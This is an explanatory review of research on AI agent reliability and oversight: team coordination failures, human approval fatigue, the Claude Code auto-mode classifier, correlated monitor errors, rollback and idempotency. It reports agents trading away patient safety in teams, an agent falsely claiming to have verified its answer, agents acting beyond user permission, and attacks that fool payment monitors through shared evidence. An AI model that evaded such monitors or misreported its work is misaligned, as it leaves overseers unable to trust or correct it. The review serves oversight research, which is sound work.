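| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the amount of text in the run records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean 17 times as many failures. Independent teams failed only about 18% more often than single agents, and the other structures did about as well as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at 1.1 to 1.3 times. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once they had accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66).

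The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that agents catch errors by checking one another's work. On average, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more.

Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, centralized teams did 81% better than single agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent did the only necessary step, while a second looked up a recipe and a third checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

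### When agents leave a problem to someone else

The teams studied so far mostly failed at tasks that everyone wanted done. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined a different failure, in which a team gives safety less weight than the same model does alone.

In their main experiment, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27, which costs an average of

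(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for every agent in each comparison, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

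The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are less likely to help in an emergency. Each programmer had a module to finish, and none was responsible for how the whole program behaved. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had seen that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did.

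Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for those three behaviors, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned the behaviors at random. For example, a team that tended to save money for some other reason might also have tested less.

Changing who was responsible provides a more direct test. The team's score rose by 26 points when the manager had to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and by 32 points when the manager also documented the safety requirements. Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to check the whole system for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models.

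Teams also did worse on safety in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. The mechanism was less clear here, because the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The gap was 12 to 17 points for most models but only 3 points for Mythos Preview, so a model with a small gap on one task may have a larger one on another.

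Both tasks forced a trade-off, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, in line with one of its instructions. The results show that dividing the work changed the team's priorities, but not that teams make more mistakes.

### Judgments and reruns

Both the readings and the experiments show that agents often fail to act on visible evidence of a problem. Wang and colleagues found this in failed runs, Zhao and colleagues found it more often in failures than in successes, and teams in the sepsis experiment were less likely to fix harm that they had seen. The sepsis experiment also showed an earlier failure, in which nobody runs the test that would produce the evidence.

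The studies agree less on timing. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an experiment that restarted agents from successive points along failed coding runs and measured how the chance of success changed. In one set of 12 runs, the decisive step came in the first half of the run nine times. Its position ranged from 2% to 98% of the way through, with a median of about 40%, later than the 25% implied by Zhao and colleagues' medians. The chance of success dropped sharply at one step in some runs and declined gradually in others, as in the runs where Rahman and colleagues found no turning point.

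The two methods differ more on what would have prevented a failure. For each of the 95 runs, the AI annotator judged which kinds of check could have caught the error in time. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have restarted with the same bad plan, brief or stopping rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rerun any agent with a check in place.

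A check that could have detected an error might still not have prevented the failure, because the agent might have ignored the warning, as agents did in the 19 runs where they acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Adding reviewers did not reliably help in the sepsis experiment, where their role was roughly that of the independent judge. Failed runs also can't show how often a check would have interrupted work that was going well.

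Rerunning a failed task once with an added check doesn't show that the check helped, because the agent might have succeeded the second time anyway. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, one failed run came from a task on which the agent's estimated chance of success from the start was 100%, while for another the estimate was 12%. Almost any check would appear to fix the first run. To measure a check's effect, researchers have to restart the agent many times from the same point, with and without the check, and compare the success rates.

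## Experiments on human and automatic oversight

Developers often rely on a person to approve or monitor an agent's actions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this job gets harder as the machine improves. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

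An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do it. She takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual. She also needs time to understand the situation. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden alarm leaves no time for that.

Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible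 task".

### Automation bias and complacency

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency, the tendency to check a system less after it has worked well for a while. People agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before making their own. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their specialty, and explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. Asking people to record their own answer first can counter over-reliance, but early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to do this.

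Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents stop practicing the judgment that supervision requires. Their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than their evidence for inattention. It includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures how well people supervise agents.

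### Four ways to oversee an agent

Oversight can take place before an action, during a run or after it, and another model can do some of the checking.

| Arrangement | What the overseer sees | Time to act | What is too late to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One proposed action, often with the agent's description of it | No fixed limit, because the agent waits | Earlier actions, including any that the person approved by mistake |
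| Intervention during a run | A live stream of steps and screens | Often seconds before the next step | Any irreversible step that the agent finished before the person reacted |
| Review afterwards | The result and the trajectory | As long as the reviewer can spare | Payments, sent messages and deleted files that had no copy |
| Automatic check by another model | The proposed action and whatever context the developer supplies | A moment before the action | Any irreversible action that the checker allows |

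Intervention during a run suits slow failures. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for agents that use a web browser, combines several forms of oversight. It lets the user take over the browser at any time, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and summarizes the run at the end.

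### The load on a person who approves everything

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests for approval a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request then arrives every five days on average, or 73 times a year. If the reviewer properly reads a share a of the requests, and recognizes a dangerous one with probability d when she reads it, she catches

73 × a × d

dangerous requests a year. If she reads everything and recognizes 90% of the dangers, she catches 66. At 30 seconds per request, this takes 100 minutes a day. If she reads only one request in five, she catches 13.

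False alarms make it harder to keep reading. If she refuses 3% of the safe requests, she makes six mistaken refusals a day, or 33 for every dangerous request she stops. Each one delays the work and teaches her that her suspicions are usually wrong.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous request, after reviewing ℓ requests, is

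r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first but only one danger in five from the 65th request on. Over a day of 200 requests this averages 38%, or about 28 of the 73 dangers in a year.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions of a coding agent. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%. The result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Turan had also labeled two thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The simulation therefore shows how more review can reduce safety, but not how much review is best with human reviewers.

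### People who check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome.

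In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something to check the code beyond running the compulsory checks. But participants looked into a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence of the fault in 35. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced the evidence but failed to recognize it, much as agents overlook evidence in their own trajectories.

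Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of success. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

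Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with complacency. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults before they saw how their first three solutions had done and 51% afterward, although practice could also explain the rise.

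Better explanations of what an agent did could help people oversee it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of explanation in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. For one task in the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent's answer was wrong in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket, and only three participants noticed.

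The second study compared summaries of finished runs. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty.

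In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list to the full record of the run. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The check marks may be one reason, because the display put a green check mark next to a requirement whenever the agent's own record described it as met, even if this was false.

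All these participants worked on short tasks chosen by researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticizes the field for relying on artificial checking tasks, and studies software developers who use agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in that study assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Neither reading the plan nor running the tests would reveal the silent faults in the Python experiment.

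### When a classifier does the approving

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting in which a classifier makes these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The company made this setting the default for individual and team plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for its plan and keeps instructions planted in outside text from reaching the classifier. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the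 first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

The full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

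If those rates held for the 200 daily requests in the earlier example, the classifier would flag 61 of the 73 dangerous requests in a year, with less than one false alarm a day. A person who checked only the flagged requests and recognized 90% of the dangerous ones would stop 55. The quick first pass misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it would raise 17 false alarms a day. Sending its alarms straight to the person would stop more dangerous requests only if she still recognized at least 80% of those she saw.

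Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). At the testers' rate, a reviewer would stop 10 of the 73 dangerous requests a year.

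Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop could reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

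The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The experiment compared how often testers and the classifier caught dangerous commands, but not how often they blocked safe ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the rate alone isn't evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment is much better evidence of reflexive clicking. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people do pay attention when deciding what the agent should build, although they may reject plans more out of taste than caution.

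Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found severe harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode and may do different work in each. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

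### Checkers that share blind spots

In Anthropic's experiment, a person and a classifier together would have caught few more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 at their usual rate, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

The same problem limits what a second automatic checker can add. Suppose checker A accepts 10% of dangerous actions and checker B accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of dangerous actions get past both. If A also accepts every dangerous action that B accepts, 5% get past both, the same as with B alone.

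Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 0.5% to 2.5%. Out of 10,000 dangerous actions, about 250 would get past both checkers instead of 50.

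Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.26 for mixed pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

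*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so accurate models may miss each other's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two kinds of automatic judge. These studies used questions, factual claims and grading tasks, so the correlations for agents' actions may differ. A checker with separate evidence, such as one that looks up a flight in the airline's timetable, might share fewer errors with the agent than a model reading the same text would.

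### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

If people are poor at supervising agents, one response is to limit what agents can do. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks grow as people give up control. An agent that writes new code can act in ways its developers did not foresee when they designed its safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify the risks, and prefer agents that people can still partly control.

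Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error, or that very capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such an AI. But their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which an agent becomes more helpful with each increase in autonomy. Their argument would be stronger if they claimed that the added risks outweigh the added help.

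In their table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. Their written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment. A ban on fully autonomous agents would cover products already in wide use under the first definition, but would mainly require firm limits on what agents can reach under the second.

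The main alternative is to let agents do routine work alone and reserve human attention for consequential actions. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses such a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Agents would respond first when a company's software fails and call a person only for problems they could not solve.

Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but worries about the exceptions. An agent may try several repairs and make the problem worse before anyone is called in. That person must then deal with a fault that was too hard for the agent, in a system the agent has changed and may still be changing. This is the problem of taking over that Bainbridge described, but the person has less time to understand the situation and less recent practice.

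The experiments support selective oversight rather than approval of every action, because people who approve everything catch few dangers. They don't refute the case against full autonomy, since a firm limit on an agent's access works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy by citing a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. Someone approving an agent's description of its own action usually lacks such independent evidence.

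A weakness of selective oversight is that someone must decide in advance which actions are consequential. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment, for example, was doing the routine task of freeing disk space. Firm limits on access, combined with human approval for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, would reduce reliance on that judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) recommend both, along with regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Bainbridge had warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors might avoid this loss of trust if reviewers knew about them, but the Python experiment suggests that the extra care could wear off after a single correct task. Mitchell and colleagues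 drew most of their proposals from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on people supervising agents.

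## Experiments on methods for making agents more reliable

Developers can also try to prevent mistakes or limit their damage. One method is redundancy, in which a system produces the same step several times and acts on the answer that wins a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

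### Voting on very small steps

Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, to choose each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one led every other by three votes, then used that answer as the starting point for the next move. It finished the puzzle without an error. Leading models that try to solve the whole puzzle alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

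The chance that a vote picks the correct answer follows from a symmetry. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and every wrong answer is the same, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k after w wrong votes. It contains w + k correct votes, so its probability is

p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w.

Turning every correct vote into a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of w. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the odds of a correct decision are also (p/(1 − p))^k, and the chance of one is

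p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each answer is 99% likely to be correct and the winning answer needs a lead of four votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 98.9%. With a lead of three it is 34%, and without voting it is practically zero. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

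Each step takes roughly k/(2p − 1) answers, or slightly more than four in this example. This number grows slowly with task length. At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

The method depends on splitting the task into small steps, because the system counts two answers as agreeing only if they match exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would almost never agree, and the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much, according to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive. Each step must also make sense without the full history. The position of the disks is enough to determine the next move, but the right flight for a passenger may depend on something she said ten messages ago.

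For voting to work, the errors must also be mostly independent from one answer to the next. A model could average 99% accuracy because it always gets the same one step in 100 wrong, and voting would then choose the wrong answer at each of those steps. On a step that the model gets right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a correct decision to 16%. Voting would therefore help the erratic booking agent described earlier, which has a 10% chance of failing any task, but not the steady one, which always fails the same 10% of tasks.

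In two trial runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full puzzle, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded very long or badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because such answers were more often wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The experiment shows that voting can make the execution of a plan extremely reliable, but it was a single run on a puzzle that a short program can solve, with the strategy supplied in advance. In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, the plan was wrong, and voting on later steps would only make the agent carry out a bad plan more accurately. An agent that affects the outside world must also vote on proposed actions before taking any of them.

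### Checks that add new evidence

Asking a model to check its own work adds little if it gets no new information. Wang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that self-correction without outside feedback can fail to improve a model's reasoning and can even make it worse. A model that has misread a fare rule may well make the same mistake when it rereads the text, and a model that rechecks a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Self-correction helped more when the model received feedback or answered separate questions about its claims.

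A checker can have high overall accuracy and still add little. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of runs, and a checker accepts every correct result and half of the wrong ones. The checker is right 95% of the time but misses half of the errors. The share of the agent's errors that the checker accepts is therefore a better measure of its value than overall accuracy.

Whether monitors rely on separate evidence can matter more than how many monitors there are. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Zanolini (2026) on automatic monitors that approve payments. Every attack that reliably fooled the monitors came through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

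Software tests provide evidence of this kind, because a failing test can contradict an agent's belief that its code works. Agents on SWE-bench often solved the task even after making a mistake they had not noticed. Rahman and colleagues attribute these recoveries to failing tests and error messages. But someone has to write the tests, and the tests check only the requirements that person thought of.

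An agent can also recheck a belief by looking at the environment. In Li's simulated services, if a charge had gone through but the reply was lost, the agent could find the charge in the list of charges. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated such a charge in 0.5% of episodes, and weaker models in 18%. If the original request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and even the leading models often sent a duplicate. Waiting before looking again helped if the longest possible delay was short and known. When delays varied widely, even an hour of waiting per episode worked less well than giving every request an idempotency key.

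LongHorizon-Harness, another system that Wang and colleagues review, rechecks the agent's notes. It stores the state of the task outside the model's input and, before each planning decision, updates it with facts verified in the environment. Its developers reported better results on command-line and desktop tasks, though it needs extra lookups.

Model judges can examine qualities that no test covers, but they can overlook faults in a run because its final answer is correct. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have independently verified every condition in the question. Many of the judges given only a plain prompt reported no errors.

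### Training a checker and choosing among runs

On the TRAVERSE benchmark, large models seldom found the first mistake in a long run. They were also unreliable at the easier task of telling whether a run contained any mistake. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged contained no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

Rahman and colleagues therefore trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect. It learned first from written analyses that matched the labels, then by reinforcement learning. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage the model from simply approving every step. Averaging the accuracy on correct steps and the accuracy on incorrect steps would give 0.5 to a checker that did this. For failed runs, Rahman and colleagues instead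 multiplied the two accuracies, which gives that checker zero for its step labels.

On software and terminal tasks, Scout found the first mistake in a run more often than the much larger models did. It could also do this in biological data analysis, which it was not trained on. Rahman and colleagues then gathered several runs of each task and used Scout to pick the run most likely to be correct. They generated the biology runs themselves and took the others from an existing collection.

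| Benchmark | Runs to choose from per task | Success of a single run | Success of the run Scout chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Having more attempts does not fully explain the improvement on Terminal-Bench, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 84.3% when it chose from the same runs. However, most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably helped it there. The SWE-bench result is less impressive because Scout solved only six more of the 500 tasks than the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which succeeded on 76.8% in a single run.

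Choosing among finished runs doesn't correct the mistakes in any of them, so it fails if every run is wrong. It also multiplies the computation by the number of runs and requires an environment that can be reset, so it works for writing a patch but not for buying a ticket. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a checker like Scout to stop an agent at its first mistake. That would suit an agent buying tickets better, but choosing among finished runs doesn't test whether an agent would use the checker's warning.

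### Checkpoints and repeated payments

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's memory and of the files or systems under the harness's control. After a mistake, the harness can roll back, which means restoring the copy and letting the agent continue from there. *TrajAD* (2026) automates rollback with a model that examines the trajectory at fixed intervals, identifies the faulty step and returns the environment to its state before that step. If the model picks a step after the actual error, as TrajAudit did in most of its wrong guesses, the rollback would leave the error in place.

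Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not reverse what it has done in other systems. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint, the agent pays an airline $180 for a fare difference, and the harness then restores the checkpoint because of a later mistake. The airline still has the money, but the restored agent has no record of paying and may pay again. An idempotency key doesn't prevent the second payment if the model writes the request again and the harness attaches a different key.

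Wu and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Wang and colleagues, examined rollback in five agent frameworks and demonstrated double payment and unauthorized email forwarding. A safer design keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. If the restored agent requests a payment it has already made, the harness can return the recorded result instead of sending the request again. To do this, the harness must recognize which actions are irreversible and match the new request to the old one.

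In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover when a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. They ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. Across 12 tasks and two small open models, agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the matching run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The table compares three ways of recovering.

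| Method | Recovery when the normal run succeeded | Faulty runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the request | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local log of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The local log barely helped because it recorded that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it. Sah and colleagues gave this method no way to query the service or undo a mistake, so the result is weak evidence of how logs with those abilities would perform.

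Keys worked perfectly where the service supported them, raising recovery from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. But only three of the 12 tasks used such services, and in five others every retry produced a duplicate. The average gain of 10.7 percentage points therefore depends mainly on which services are in the test, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 24 points. All three methods did badly when a fault occurred halfway through an action with several parts.

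Intervening can also make a run worse. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Xiao and colleagues (2026), in which the same recovery step rescued some runs and disrupted others. A program that decided when to intervene raised the success rate.

### Undo, staging and permissions

When an agent can't roll back a change directly, it may be able to offset it with another action, such as a refund. Planarian, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' review, saves the agent's local state and records an offsetting action for each remote change, then carries out those actions during a rollback. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't truly be reversed, and a refund can fail. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

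Staged execution delays an agent's actions so that they don't need to be undone. Cordon, also in the review, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking them together. If the check fails, the harness discards them and no message or payment goes out. The delay is a drawback, and staging doesn't suit actions whose results the agent needs for its next step. For example, an agent can't put a booking reference in a hotel message while the booking is still in the outbox.

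Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from unnoticed mistakes. In Thaman's experiment, restrictions prevented most exploits without reducing the number of completed tasks. But permissions are hard to set when the necessary tools can't be identified in advance, as with AgentDojo's tool filter. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules, can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them. Even well-chosen permissions allow ordinary mistakes, such as spending an approved $200 on the wrong flight.

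### What developers can prove

Developers can also reason mathematically about permission rules. Suppose ordinary software refuses any payment that would take the total above $200. If every payment must pass through that software, and the software keeps an accurate total, a developer can prove that the agent never spends more than $200. The proof holds whatever the model requests. Qi and colleagues apply checks of this kind to the agent's plan before execution and to each tool call.

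Li gives a proof of this type for idempotency keys. The proof assumes that a service executes at most one request per key and that the agent repeats its request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgment. At most one copy of the request takes effect because all copies share a key, and at least one does because the agent keeps trying until the service acknowledges it. The action therefore happens exactly once, however late the first request arrives.

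In the experiments, models sometimes broke the proof's second assumption by leaving out the key or changing it on a retry. Having a program outside the model attach the keys made the assumption hold in practice. With this program and keys available for every request, agents completed the task with no duplicates in 99% of episodes. When keys were not available for every request, even an ideal recovery program that could see requests still in transit reached only 87%.

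Controls that are each proven to work may not cover everything when combined. According to Wang and colleagues, each control must guarantee everything the next one assumes. If version 5 of a program passes a test and the agent then releases version 6, the test result doesn't cover the release. Similarly, a guarantee about one agent's data may not hold when that agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues (2026) found this for CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions.

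There is no comparable proof that the model will judge well. Software can check a precise condition such as "spends at most $200", but "chooses the flight the passenger would want" depends on facts and preferences that the specification may leave out. A proof also can't show that the $200 limit was the right rule.

### Training for reliability

Ordinary training rewards an agent for completing tasks, which gives it no reason to stop when it is likely to fail. If success earns 1 point and both stopping and failing earn nothing, attempting the task is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success. Suppose instead that failure costs c points. With a chance of success q, an attempt is better than stopping only if

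q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of 9 points, the agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 90%. This rule is useful only if the agent can estimate that chance.

READY, a business-agent study that Wang and colleagues cite, shows how useful such estimates may be. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The second system was probably better at identifying which cases needed review.

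Rewarding average success doesn't target consistency either, since the steady and the erratic booking agents would receive the same reward. Rewarding an agent only when four runs of the same task all succeed would favor the steady one, but each reward would require four times as many runs.

*AgentRefine* (2025) trains agents on runs that include a mistake and then its correction, to help them handle unfamiliar tasks. Most corrections in its training data follow a mistake that lasts one turn. Long runs pose a harder problem. Rahman and colleagues found that more than 80% of failed runs on software and terminal tasks ended with a step that looked correct. An agent trained to react to immediate errors may not learn to question an assumption it made 20 steps earlier.

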